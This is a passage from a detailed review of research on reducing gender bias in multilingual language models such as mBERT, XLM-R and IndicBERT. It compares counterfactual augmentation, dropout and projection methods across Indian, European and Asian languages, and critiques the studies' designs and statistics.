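| English only | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Target only | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
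| Target plus English | – | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Six pooled | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

English counterfactuals reduced bias in English in both XLM-R and mBERT, but the effect mostly did not carry over to the Indian languages. XLM-R's score fell from 0.78 to 0.61 in English but stayed at 0.83 in Hindi, and its average fall across the six Indian languages was about a quarter of the fall in English. mBERT's score fell from 0.88 to 0.68 in English but rose from 0.87 to 0.90 in Hindi.

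IndicBERT's English score was 0.70 both before and after English-only training, so there was no improvement in English to carry over. The unchanged average for the Indian languages is therefore not a failure of transfer. IndicBERT's Punjabi score still fell by 0.12, and its Marathi score rose by 0.09. Individual scores can evidently move by about a tenth for no clear reason, and the paper gives only one figure for each combination of model, setup and language, so differences of a few hundredths in a single language mean very little.

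Pooled training lowered the Punjabi score in XLM-R from 0.92 to 0.61, the largest fall in the experiment. The pool's narrow lead in XLM-R depends on this result. Without Punjabi, training on the target language plus English did better, averaging 0.78 over the remaining languages against the pool's 0.81. For Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi, adding English to the target language worked better than adding five other Indian languages.

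In mBERT, pooling reduced the Bengali score from 0.93 to 0.80 but raised the Marathi score from 0.71 to 0.88. The best evidence for pooling comes from IndicBERT, where the pool beat target plus English in all six languages, by margins ranging from 0.01 in Tamil to 0.20 in Gujarati. Across the three models, the pool scored better than target plus English in 11 of 18 comparisons, worse in 6 and the same in 1.

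Pooled training on the Indian languages also improved XLM-R's English score, lowering it from 0.78 to 0.73, although the pool contained no English. English training lowered the average score for the Indian languages by about the same amount. After pooled training, mBERT's English score was unchanged and IndicBERT's was slightly worse.

### Self-debiasing and a check with another score

For comparison, Vashishtha and colleagues tried self-debiasing, which changes a model's predictions without training it. The method puts the sentence "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender" before the text. If this makes a word more likely, the method treats the word as biased and reduces its probability in the normal output. With the researchers' settings, a word whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.14 keeps only about 14% of its original weight.

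Meade and colleagues found this method the strongest of those they compared in English. In the multilingual models it increased the measured bias, whether the added sentence was in English or in the language of the test. With the English sentence, the average over the six languages rose from 0.81 to 0.91 in mBERT and from 0.83 to 0.90 in IndicBERT. The increases were slightly smaller with the translated sentence. XLM-R changed by only 0.01 or 0.02. English scores also rose in XLM-R and IndicBERT, so applying an English method to other languages does not fully explain the problem.

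The researchers also used MBE, which compares the likelihoods of male and female sentences, to measure bias in eight non-Indian languages. Self-debiasing reduced the bias of most single-language models, with Russian and Spanish as exceptions, and an English sentence worked about as well as a translated one. The researchers suggest this may be because some English text got into these models' training data. In XLM-R, however, self-debiasing again tended to increase the bias, and they don't determine why.

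In XLM-R, English-only CDA did better than self-debiasing on MBE in every language except Spanish and Japanese. The MBE results don't strongly support the claim that English-only training is insufficient for other languages, though Vashishtha and colleagues cite them as further evidence for it. The researchers had counterfactuals only in English and the six Indian languages, and MBE covers none of those six, so they couldn't compare English-only training with target-language or pooled training on MBE.

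### Do related languages help each other?

Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that data in one language helps reduce gender bias in others with similar structure and culture. This is plausible if the models represent Hindi and Punjabi words similarly. But the pooled setup differs from the others in several ways besides containing related languages.

The difference in training length does not by itself weaken the case against English. If 50,000 steps on English do no better for Hindi than about a thousand steps on Hindi, English is less effective per training step. The difference would be a greater concern if English had done better, because longer training could have explained the result. However, very long training on English could have damaged the models' other languages, and a shorter run might have given different results.

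The pooled data contains six times as much text as the target-language data alone. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest that target-only training did poorly because it had so little data. If they are right, the larger amount of text could explain why pooled training succeeded, even if the related languages didn't help.

More text cannot be the whole explanation either. Adding English to the pool gave the models still more data, but the average score got worse in all three, by 0.03 in XLM-R, 0.02 in mBERT and 0.07 in IndicBERT. Yet adding English to a single Indian language improved the average in all three models, so neither the amount of data nor how closely the languages are related explains both results. With one run per setup, some of the pattern may be noise.

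The translated sentences were about India and included swapped Indian names, while the English-only data probably did not. This matters because the multilingual test uses only names. In English, Webster and colleagues found that swapping ordinary gendered words reduced BERT's DisCo score from 1.0 to 0.1 gendered answers per template for nouns such as "poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for names.

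They then swapped names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each replacement at random. The score for those names fell from 3.9 to 1.2, while the score for names beginning with N to Z, which they had not swapped, fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Swapping names had a much larger effect on this test than swapping words, and the effect was largest for the swapped names.

English-only training may therefore have done badly in the Indian languages partly because its data lacked Indian names, not just because the data was in English. The fall in XLM-R's English score does not show whether this is true, because the paper does not list the names used in the English test. But Indian content cannot explain why training on the pooled data beat target-only training, because both used the same sentences.

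**Language relatedness.** Every pool includes the target language, so the results do not show how well data from the other five languages works without it. The researchers also did not try a pool of unrelated languages. The only language in any pool besides the six Indian ones is English, the source of all the translations.

Tamil provides a partial test of whether pooling works better within a language family. It is Dravidian, while the other five languages are Indo-Aryan, so if family matters, Tamil should benefit less from pooling. The table shows how the DisCo score changed from training on the target language alone to training on all six, calculated from the published scores. A negative number is an improvement.

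| Language | XLM-R | mBERT | IndicBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Average of the other five | −0.08 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

Tamil improved in all three models, and in two of them it improved more than the average of the other five languages. The evidence is weak because there were only 19 pairs of Tamil names, but it doesn't support the idea that a shared language family caused the improvement. Cultural similarity could still explain it, since Tamil speakers share much with other Indians. So could grammatical structure, which languages from different families can share. Tamil, like the other five, usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence.

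The Indian-language experiments also lack a comparison with training on unswapped text. In the English experiments by Görge and colleagues, such training was enough to shift bias scores. Some of the improvement in the Indian languages may likewise come from further training on Indian-language sentences, rather than from swapping the names and pronouns in them.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

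Most of the missing comparisons could reuse the existing sentences and require only a change in what goes into the training set.

| New training set | Compare with | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Six Indian languages, 20,000 sentences in total | Target only | Mixing languages, at equal volume |
| Target language and five unrelated ones, such as Finnish, Turkish, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese | Six pooled | Kinship |
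| The five other Indian languages, without the target | Untreated model | Transfer between Indian languages |
| Six Indian languages, with sentences from general Wikipedia | Six pooled | Indian content |
| English, with the same 20,000 sentences and a single pass | Target only | Language of the training text |
| Six Indian languages, without swaps | Six pooled | The swaps themselves |

To test unrelated languages, the researchers would have to translate the same 20,000 sentences into them, so that content and volume stay the same. If Hindi improved as much alongside Finnish and Korean as it does alongside Punjabi and Marathi, the improvement would not come from the languages being related. The run without the target language would be most useful if it covered Tamil as well as the other five, because any benefit of a shared language family should be larger for those five.

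Each run would also need to be repeated several times with different random starting points to show how much the scores vary by chance. This would take little computing power. Vashishtha and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, and one pass over the six-language pool takes less than a sixth of the steps they used for English alone.

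## English, French, German and Dutch: training in one language, testing in another

Vashishtha and colleagues never trained a model on one Indian language and tested it on another, so their results don't show whether correcting a model in one language alone also reduces bias in a related one. In *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) tested this by correcting mBERT in English, French, German or Dutch, then testing each corrected model in all four. In their abstract, they call the transfer of debiasing techniques between languages "not only feasible" but promising. However, CDA left the average bias score almost unchanged, so their optimism is not based on that technique.

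### The design

The researchers compared five techniques. For CDA, they trained mBERT further on 10% of the Wikipedia in the chosen language, plus the swapped copies. Dropout, which Galea and Borg also tried in Maltese, used 10% of the same Wikipedia without swaps.

The other three are projection methods, for which the researchers used 2.5% of each Wikipedia. SentenceDebias takes sentences containing listed words, adds swapped copies, finds the main directions in which their vectors vary, and removes those directions from the model's output. INLP trains a series of classifiers to detect gender in the vectors and removes the information they rely on. DensRay calculates the gender direction differently, and the researchers applied it only to gender. They applied the other four techniques to race and religion too, using lists that pair, for example, "church" with "mosque" and "synagogue".

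The researchers needed CrowS-Pairs in four languages for the test, but only English and French versions existed. They drew three random samples and translated the pairs that had no French, German or Dutch version. Judging from the published percentages, each sample appears to have held 40 pairs for each kind of bias, which makes 120 gender pairs across the three samples, some probably repeated.

The main results are distances from the neutral score of 50, apparently calculated for each sample before averaging, so deviations above and below 50 add up instead of cancelling out. A model that chose at random between the two sentences in each pair would average a distance of about 6.3 on samples of 40 pairs. English mBERT started at 6.11, so there was no measurable bias in English for any technique to remove.

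### What CDA did

The table shows the distance from 50 after CDA, averaged over gender, race and religion. Lower is better. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

| Test language | Untouched | Trained in English | Trained in French | Trained in German | Trained in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.11 | 13.43 | 9.44 | 10.19 | 7.69 |
| French | 11.11 | 12.60 | 10.00 | 8.43 | 9.07 |
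| German | 9.33 | 10.75 | 9.45 | 6.38 | 6.04 |
| Dutch | 17.66 | 16.84 | 15.05 | 17.10 | 14.69 |
| Average | 11.1 | 13.4 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 9.4 |

English-only CDA more than doubled the distance in English, increased it slightly in French and German, and reduced it slightly in Dutch. Over all 16 pairings, Reusens and colleagues report that CDA increased the distance by 0.16% (given as −0.16%, because they count reductions as positive). SentenceDebias reduced it by 13% and dropout by 10%.

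The average effect of CDA was near zero, but the effect varied widely by training language. Training in English raised the average distance by 21%, French made almost no difference, German lowered it by 5%, and Dutch lowered it by 15%. Developers often use only English counterfactuals, which gave the worst result in the table.

As in Maltese, comparing CDA with dropout gives a rough check on whether the word swaps themselves help. Dropout's average distance was lower than CDA's for every training language, with 11.3 against 13.4 for English and 9.1 against 9.4 for Dutch. On this overall measure, swapping words worked no better than further training with a higher dropout rate.

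CDA does better when only the gender pairs are counted. Its average gender score was lower than dropout's in 15 of the 16 language pairings, by about two points overall. This is weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because all 16 comparisons reuse the same few gender pairs, but it is what one would expect if the gender swaps had some effect.

### Overcorrection

Suppose a model scores 56 on a set of gender pairs, where 50 is neutral. Training in the test language lowers the score by 19 points, to 37. Training in another language might lower it by only 8 points, to 48, which is closer to neutral. If the model had started at 69, training in the test language would have given the better result, bringing the score to 50 rather than 61.

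Reusens and colleagues call this overcompensation, and use it to explain why training in the test language worked best only for German when results were averaged over all the techniques. The best training language was Dutch for the English test, German for the French test and French for the Dutch test. They argue that training in the test language is often too strong and reverses the bias, but that German could benefit from a strong correction because it had the highest initial gender score, 60.9.

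The gender scores for SentenceDebias fit this explanation well. Correcting the model in English or French lowered the Dutch score from 56.3 to 49.6, while correcting in Dutch lowered it to 47.1, past the neutral score of 50. The French score fell from 50.8 to 50.0 with correction in English or German, and to 46.7 with correction in French. Correcting in German lowered the German score from 60.9 to exactly 50.0. These gaps are small, though, since three points on 120 pairs is fewer than four pairs.

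CDA fits much less well. The next table gives its average gender scores themselves, not their distance from 50.

| Test language | Untouched | Trained in English | Trained in French | Trained in German | Trained in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| French | 50.8 | 59.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| German | 60.9 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Dutch | 56.3 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 |

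When the training and test languages were the same, every average score stayed above 50. The averages therefore show no overcorrection for gender, though some individual runs may have fallen below 50. Training in the test language usually did not lower the score the most. It did for Dutch, but the German score fell more after training in Dutch or English than after training in German.

English-only CDA lowered the German gender bias score by almost 8 points, raised the French score by almost 9, and barely changed the Dutch score. The German result is the best evidence in the experiment that the effect of gender CDA can carry over from English. Part of the drop may come from further training, since English-only dropout also lowered the German score, to 56.7.

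Religion accounts for about three-quarters of the large rise in English. After English CDA, the religion score rose from 60.0 to 75.3, so the model preferred the stereotyped sentences more often than before. The race score fell from 44.2 to 39.7, further below the neutral 50, while the gender score was as close to 50 as before. The rise is therefore not mainly overcorrection either, although Baesens and Reusens (2024) explain the English results that way in *Is LLM Bias Language Specific?*, a magazine article on the research. Averaging gender with race and religion makes CDA look much worse in English than the gender results alone would.

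Overcorrection with CDA does occur in other settings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used counterfactual examples to correct reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. This reduced the models' preference for jargon and vague answers. But the models already favoured flattery less than people did, so there was no excess to remove, as with English mBERT. Reducing that preference further raised the measured error from 40.6% to 44.4%.

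### Related languages

French was the best training language for the Dutch test, even though French is a Romance language and English, German and Dutch are all Germanic. If language family determined how well a correction transfers, German and Dutch should have been the best training languages for each other.

That pairing supports only limited conclusions, because the differences are small and the ranking changes with the technique. Averaging the published scores over the five techniques gives the Dutch test a distance of 14.8 after French training and 15.2 after Dutch training. On the German test, German training beat Dutch training by about 0.1. With CDA alone, Dutch was the best training language for the English, German and Dutch tests, and German was best for the French test.

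The unequal effects between Dutch and German are a stronger objection to kinship as the explanation. CDA in Dutch reduced the German distance by 35%, from 9.33 to 6.04, but CDA in German reduced the Dutch distance by only 3%, from 17.66 to 17.10, and was the least effective of the four languages for Dutch. Kinship is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference on its own.

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) gives some further evidence that similarity is not the main factor. It reports that a language's share of a model's original training data predicts transfer better than how similarly the model represents sentences in the two languages. It also advises caution about relying on transfer at all.

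None of this rules out a benefit from related languages. All four are spoken in neighbouring countries with much shared culture, and comparing close relatives can't show how they differ from distant ones. The limitations section of the original paper describes the languages as closely related and from a similar culture, which is more useful here than Baesens and Reusens's description of them as "a diverse group". Zhou and Lu, who followed the original paper in using Wikipedia text, tested a wider range of languages.

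The experiment also has no pooled training set, so it cannot show whether French and German together would have helped Dutch more than either did alone, the question that pooling in the Indian languages raised.

### Grammatical gender and the size of Dutch

Reusens and colleagues suggest that training in French or German may affect gender more strongly because those languages have grammatical gender. They say that English and Dutch do not, but Dutch nouns do have gender and take either *de* or *het*. This distinction no longer separates masculine from feminine, so Dutch adjectives do not change with a person's gender as French ones do.

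Even with that correction, the CDA scores don't support the suggestion. Averaged over the four tests, the gender score fell from 54.3 before training to 52.9 with French training, 52.5 with German and 51.9 with Dutch. Training in Dutch, which lacks French-style agreement, had the largest effect on the gender score.

Gender agreement in French and German might instead have weakened CDA, because the word lists contain no articles and the paper describes no step to correct the grammar after a swap. For example, *le boulanger* ("the baker") would become *le boulangère* rather than *la boulangère*.

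The Dutch swaps may contain errors too. The researchers tried to leave out words with several meanings, but their Dutch list includes *zijn*, which means both "his" and "are". Unless the program checked each word's grammatical role, it would turn *ze zijn moe* ("they are tired") into *ze haar moe* ("they her tired"). Such errors could be frequent, because "are" is a common word. If they were, the quality of the Dutch swaps would be unlikely to explain why Dutch training worked best.

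The researchers attribute the success of Dutch to mBERT's original training data, which contained less Dutch than English, French or German. Further training might let the model learn fairer associations while it learns more Dutch. They therefore recommend using CDA and dropout in the language with the least data.

An experiment with English, French, German and Dutch cannot show what CDA would do in a language with little data, because even Dutch, which has the least of the four, has plenty. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) sorted 99 of the model's languages by the size of their Wikipedias. English had 15.5 gigabytes, French and German each had between 2.8 and 5.7, and Dutch had between 0.7 and 1.4, which still placed it among the 18 largest. The model's performance dropped sharply only for languages with less than about 0.04 gigabytes, such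 as Punjabi and Swahili.

Taking 10% of each Wikipedia also creates a confound. At the sizes Wu and Dredze list, the English portion would contain 11 to 22 times as much text as the Dutch one. If each model made a single pass over its text, the English models trained far longer. That may have damaged their other languages, which could explain why English did worst.

With dropout, as with CDA, the average distance was lowest after Dutch training, followed by German, French and English. Dropout involves no swaps, so the ranking probably depends more on the text or the amount of training than on the counterfactuals. Training each model on the same amount of text would separate these two explanations.

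### Whether the samples represent the full test

Reusens and colleagues chose samples of 40 after comparing samples of different sizes with the full English test. They required a correlation of at least 75% between the scores, which samples of 40 met for both English BERT and mBERT. But the scores could correlate perfectly and still be at the wrong level, for example if every sample score were 10 points higher than the full-test score.

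Something like this seems to have happened in Dutch. Strazda and Spanakis translated almost the whole test (1,463 pairs) for *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025). Névéol, Dupont and colleagues had already done the same in French for *French CrowS-Pairs* (2022), and had also added new sentences. Both teams tested mBERT without debiasing. The table compares their scores with the starting scores on the small samples.

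| Language and test set | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, small samples | 50.8 | 59.2 | 71.7 |
| French, full set | 48.0 | 47.3 | 51.3 |
| Dutch, small samples | 56.3 | 65.8 | 80.8 |
| Dutch, full set | 52.3 | 51.6 | 69.3 |

The three Dutch sample scores correlate with the full scores at about 0.9 but are 10 points higher on average. The French sample scores are nearly 12 points higher. Random sampling can't easily explain the 20-point gap for French religion, because the original test has only 105 religion pairs and three samples of 40 would cover most of them. The translations differ, and the teams may also have used different versions of mBERT or calculated the likelihoods differently. Much of the race and religion bias that the techniques were supposed to remove in French and Dutch does not appear in the larger tests.

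There was also little gender bias to remove. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* that a score on 40 pairs must exceed 62.5 to be significantly above 50. Before CDA, the model's average gender score was below this threshold in all four languages. Treating the three samples as 120 separate pairs would lower the threshold to about 57.5, and only German, at 60.9, would exceed it. Comparing the same pairs before and after training would be a more sensitive test, but the paper does not report one for CDA.

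Peng and colleagues also used the same samples to test SentenceDebias and INLP on Aya Expanse, a generative model with 8 billion parameters. Again, the best training language was often not the test language, but the encouraging average result for SentenceDebias did not hold for Aya. Correcting Aya in English changed the average distance from 16.9 to 16.1 in French and from 11.4 to 11.7 in German, and left it unchanged in Dutch. SentenceDebias worked better after the researchers mapped sentences from all four languages into a shared set of vectors.

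Translated American stereotypes may also be the wrong test for French. Névéol and colleagues collected 210 stereotypes from French speakers. mBERT scored 57.1 on these, just outside the range expected by chance, and 50.2 on the 1,467 pairs translated from the American test. A test that contains few of the stereotypes the model learned from French text could therefore make a correction seem unnecessary or too strong.

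Fort and colleagues have since translated 1,677 pairs into German, and mBERT scored 52.95 on them across all kinds of bias. Versions with more than 1,400 pairs now exist in all four languages, so a repeat of the experiment would no longer need samples of 40.

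## Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian: how much of an English-only correction carries over

English-only CDA gave the worst average result when Reusens and colleagues tested mBERT in English, French, German and Dutch. Two other research groups got better results from training multilingual models on English counterfactuals alone, in tests that included languages much less like English, such as Russian, Turkish, Chinese, Thai and Indonesian.

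### An add-on module trained in English

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, kept mBERT's original parameters fixed and inserted an adapter, a small extra network, into each of its 12 layers. Only the adapters learned from the counterfactuals. Each adapter compresses the 768 numbers that represent a word in its layer to 48, expands them to 768 again, and adds the result to the layer's output. In symbols,

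$$\text{Adapter}(h,r)=U\,g(Dh)+r$$

where $r$ is the layer's output, $h$ is a rescaled version of it, $D$ and $U$ are the matrices that compress and expand, and $g$ is a simple non-linear function. The adapters have 12 × 2 × 768 × 48 = 884,736 parameters in total, less than 1% of BERT's 110 million. This makes them cheap to train, and developers can take them out again.

The training text had 105 million sentences, including the swapped copies, from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The adapters were trained on the originals first, then the copies, so training ended on text with the opposite skew. This may help explain why the same method overcorrected English BERT on a word-association test, moving the effect size from 0.79 to −0.98. The starting value was not statistically significant, so there may also have been little bias to remove.

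To test transfer to German, Lauscher and colleagues used Bartl and colleagues' English and German sentences about occupations. The score is the average gap between an occupation's effect on the probability of a male word and its effect on the matching female word. With the adapters, the gap fell by 63% in English (from 0.81 to 0.30) and by 39% in German (from 1.10 to 0.67), although the adapters were trained without German counterfactuals.

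Doubts about the German test weaken this result. Bartl and colleagues had found almost the same German gap for nursing as for roofing, because the endings of the job titles reveal gender. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a weaker link between *Klempnerin* ("female plumber") and *sie* ("she"), a link that is grammatically correct. Separate German scores for male-typed and female-typed jobs would help to settle this, but Lauscher and colleagues report one average across all jobs.

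They also tested seven languages for an association of men with mathematics and women with the arts. The table gives the effect sizes, where 0 is ideal.

| Test language | Untouched mBERT | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.42 | 0.20 |
| German | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Spanish | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| Italian | 1.02 | −0.25 |
| Croatian | −0.57 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| Turkish | −0.55 | −0.33 |

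Only English, Italian and Russian started with a statistically significant bias. The adapters removed most of it in English and Italian but only a sixth of it in Russian. The average absolute bias across the six languages other than English fell by 35%, compared with 86% in English.

The individual scores are unreliable. They come from averaging a word's vectors over 13 layers, and when the researchers repeated the test without the first layer, the Italian score before debiasing moved from 1.02 to −0.55 and the Croatian score from −0.57 to 1.08. In the repeated test, the Italian and Spanish scores are identical both before and after debiasing, which suggests a copying error. The abstract describes the transfer to all six languages as successful, but the results section more accurately calls it "somewhat mixed, but overall encouraging".

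A correction can also fade when developers train the model for a task. Lauscher and colleagues trained English BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it pairs such as "A woman bought a car" and "A physician bought a car", where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. After 25,000 training examples, much of the debiasing adapters' benefit was lost. Freezing those adapters and training a second set for the task prevented this. The model then gave the neutral answer in 56% of cases, compared with 13% after ordinary training and 1% for BERT without debiasing, although its accuracy on the task fell by about three points. The researchers did not repeat this in other languages, where it would matter because developers often train multilingual models on English tasks.

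*Open-DeBias* (2025) reports good transfer from English to Korean for adapters trained in a different way. The researchers trained them for XLM-R on English questions from BBQ, a test of bias in question answering, and tested them on a Korean version. On questions about gender identity where the text gives too little information to answer, the adapters raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 100%. A skill learned in English can therefore carry over to Korean, but the adapters had practised BBQ's question format, so the gain is not purely a reduction in bias.

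### English counterfactuals tested in five languages

Zhou and Lu trained XLM-R on 514,084 English Wikipedia articles with swapped copies. They also tried dropout and SentenceDebias, again using only English text. The table shows how far each method lowered the bias score, in percent. (The paper prints the figures as negative numbers, which by its own formula would mean that bias rose, but the text describes them as reductions.)

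| Test language | CDA | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.69 | 9.55 | 22.42 |
| Russian | 6.30 | 4.96 | 23.86 |
| Chinese | 5.29 | 2.67 | 37.96 |
| Indonesian | 5.06 | 5.13 | 22.93 |
| Thai | 3.86 | 4.61 | 34.33 |

CDA lowered the score in every language. Outside English, its effect was smallest in Thai, at 30% of the English effect, and largest in Russian, at 50%. Zhou and Lu conclude that debiasing methods transfer effectively to languages with little digital text.

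CDA beat dropout, the rough check on the effect of the swaps themselves, by 3.1 percentage points in English, 2.6 in Chinese and 1.3 in Russian. The two methods were level in Indonesian, and dropout did slightly better in Thai. The experiment gives no sign that swapping words helped in these last two languages, the two that Zhou and Lu class as low-resource. The paper reports one result per method and language, without a margin of error, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

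The figures also cover race, nationality and religion. Only a quarter of the 1,042 CrowS-Pairs pairs that Zhou and Lu used are about gender. The paper doesn't break down the reductions by type of bias, only the untouched model's scores. Those scores imply that the average counts every pair equally, so the 5% fall in Indonesian could come from a 26% fall in gender bias and no change elsewhere, or entirely from other types of bias.

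### A score that measures the size of the gap

Zhou and Lu replaced the usual CrowS-Pairs score with one meant to allow comparisons between models. If $PS(s)$ is the log-likelihood of a sentence, calculated as in the original test, and $\bar s$ is the other sentence in the pair, their normalised score for a language is

$$\text{NBS}=\frac{\text{mean}\,|PS(s)-PS(\bar s)|}{W}$$

where $W$ is the average size of the log-likelihoods over all pairs and all five languages. Dividing by $W$ keeps a model from scoring high merely because it gives low probabilities to everything.

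Suppose a model gives "he is an engineer" a log-likelihood of −4.2 and "she is an engineer" −4.9. The gap of 0.7 divided by the average size of 4.55 is about 0.15, which would be the score if every pair looked like this. The paper appears to multiply by 100, which would make it 15. XLM-R started at 37 in English and 63 in Thai.

The normalised score can improve when the ordinary CrowS-Pairs score does not. If training narrows the gap from 0.7 to 0.6, the normalised score falls by about 14%, but the model still prefers the stereotyped sentence, so the pair still counts as stereotyped in the ordinary score. A fall of 5% might not change the model's preference in any pair. This could be one reason Zhou and Lu found an improvement in English while Reusens and colleagues found that CDA moved mBERT further from neutral, although the two groups also used different models.

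The normalised score also ignores direction. A preference for the less stereotyped sentence counts as bias, so a model with an ideal 50 on CrowS-Pairs could still score high. Anything that makes a model less sensitive to changes in wording will lower the score, including damage to its language ability. Zhou and Lu do not report how well XLM-R handled any of the five languages after debiasing.

### Why a direction found in English might work in Chinese

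SentenceDebias did much better than CDA in the same experiment, with reductions of 22% to 38%. Instead of training the model on the English counterfactuals, Zhou and Lu used them to find the bias direction and removed it from the model's final layer. For a vector $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the corrected vector is

$$\hat h = h-\langle h,v\rangle v$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. The model uses the same final layer for every language. If it represents the difference between "he" and "she" in the same direction as the difference between their Chinese equivalents, removing the English direction also removes the Chinese one. Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, had already reported removing bias from Chinese with English training data alone.

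Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested how far languages share these directions in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*. They trained simple classifiers to predict a person's gender from mBERT's vectors for online biographies in English, French and Spanish. A classifier trained on French biographies was right for 98.1% of the English ones, compared with 99.3% for a classifier trained on English biographies. Gender therefore looks much the same in mBERT's vectors for the two languages.

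They then used INLP to find 100 gender directions in one language and removed them from the vectors of all three. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a new classifier could still predict gender correctly. The last column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

| Biographies | Untouched | English removal | French removal | Spanish removal | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
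| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 53.7 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 71.5 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 |

Removal worked completely within a language but hardly at all across languages. Gonen and colleagues' explanation is that the strongest gender directions are similar in all three languages, but each language also has weaker ones of its own.

Even a single, imperfectly matched direction could produce both results. Suppose, for illustration, that the English and French gender directions have a cosine of 0.8. A classifier that uses the English direction captures 80% of the difference between men and women in French, which is plenty for sorting biographies. But removing the English direction from a French vector leaves $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$, or 60%, of the gender component, and a new classifier can find it.

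This does not rule out the gains that Zhou and Lu report. A classifier can detect even a weak gender signal, whereas word probabilities may depend mostly on the strongest directions, which the languages share. The pronouns in the biographies also state people's gender, so the classifier measures whether gender is present rather than whether the model stereotypes.

A shared gender direction makes it harder to explain why the reduction was larger in Chinese (38%) than in English (22%), since a direction calculated from English sentences should fit English best. Perhaps the direction also encoded something unrelated to gender, and removing it made the model less sensitive to wording in general. Removing a random direction of the same length would be an easy way to check this.

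### Weaker transfer in newer models

SentenceDebias with an English bias direction changed little in Aya Expanse, the generative model that Peng and colleagues tested. They attribute this to poor alignment between languages, since the model's vectors for translations of the same sentence clustered by language.

They therefore built a space shared across languages. An encoder compresses a sentence's vector to 128 numbers, and a separate decoder for each language expands them again. They trained this network on 152,938 sets of matching sentences from TED talks, requiring it to reconstruct both the original vector and the translation's vector from the same 128 numbers. This places a sentence and its translation close together, and they remove the bias directions in this space.

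The table gives the average distance from 50 on CrowS-Pairs for gender, race and religion, using English as the source of the correction.

| Test language | Untouched | INLP, original vectors | INLP, shared space | SentenceDebias, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.17 | 13.61 | 7.50 | 10.00 |
| French | 16.94 | 15.28 | 10.56 | 9.44 |
| German | 11.39 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 6.94 |
| Dutch | 16.10 | 16.67 | 5.83 | 7.78 |

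The shared space improved both methods in all four languages, by as much as 65% for INLP in Dutch. But these scores come from Reusens and colleagues' samples of 40 pairs, on which a model choosing at random would average about 6.3. Compressing each vector to 128 numbers must lose some information, and a model whose vectors no longer captured the sentence would also score near 6.3. The main comparison doesn't include a model whose vectors pass through the shared space without debiasing, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from compression alone.

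Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, used a practical task instead. A classifier predicts people's professions from the model's vectors for their biographies, and the score is the gap between how often it is right for men and for women. Their basic method removes the directions that vary most closely with gender. The multilingual version repeats this for different combinations of languages, to catch directions that wouldn't be found using one language alone. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

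| Model and test language | Untouched | English data only | Test language only | Other languages combined | All languages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, German | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 25.4 |
| mBERT, French | 22.8 | 22.0 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 26.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 25.0 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 21.3 |
| Mistral 7B, German | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
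| Mistral 7B, French | 23.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.0 |

English data did not reduce Llama's gap in French or German, while data in the test language cut it by more than 5 points. In French, French data clearly worked best in all three models. The German results were less consistent, as English data worked better than German data for mBERT, and almost nothing worked for Mistral. Combining data from all the languages except the test language gave only small gains over English alone, and for mBERT it was worse.

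Shao and colleagues also tested Russian, using posts from the Russian version of the programming site Stack Overflow. They tried to remove information about the author's reputation on the site, so the result bears only indirectly on gender. Without Russian data, the multilingual method reduced the gap between high- and low-reputation authors by less than one point in all three models. With Russian data, it reduced the gap by 9 to 15 points, but accuracy at predicting whether a post was helpful fell by 8 to 12 points. Reputation depends partly on the same votes that define a helpful post, so removing information about reputation also removes information needed to predict helpfulness.

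### Translated pairs as a test of transfer

Zhou and Lu's Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian results all depend on sentence pairs they translated with Google Translate. Liang and colleagues, in *Multiple-Debias*, used another translation program for German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. In some languages, translation can erase the contrast a pair is meant to test. Indonesian *dia* and Thai *khao* both mean "he" or "she", so an English pair that differs only in its pronoun may become two identical sentences. These get the same score, which counts as no bias. Zhou and Lu mention these pronouns but do not describe removing such pairs.

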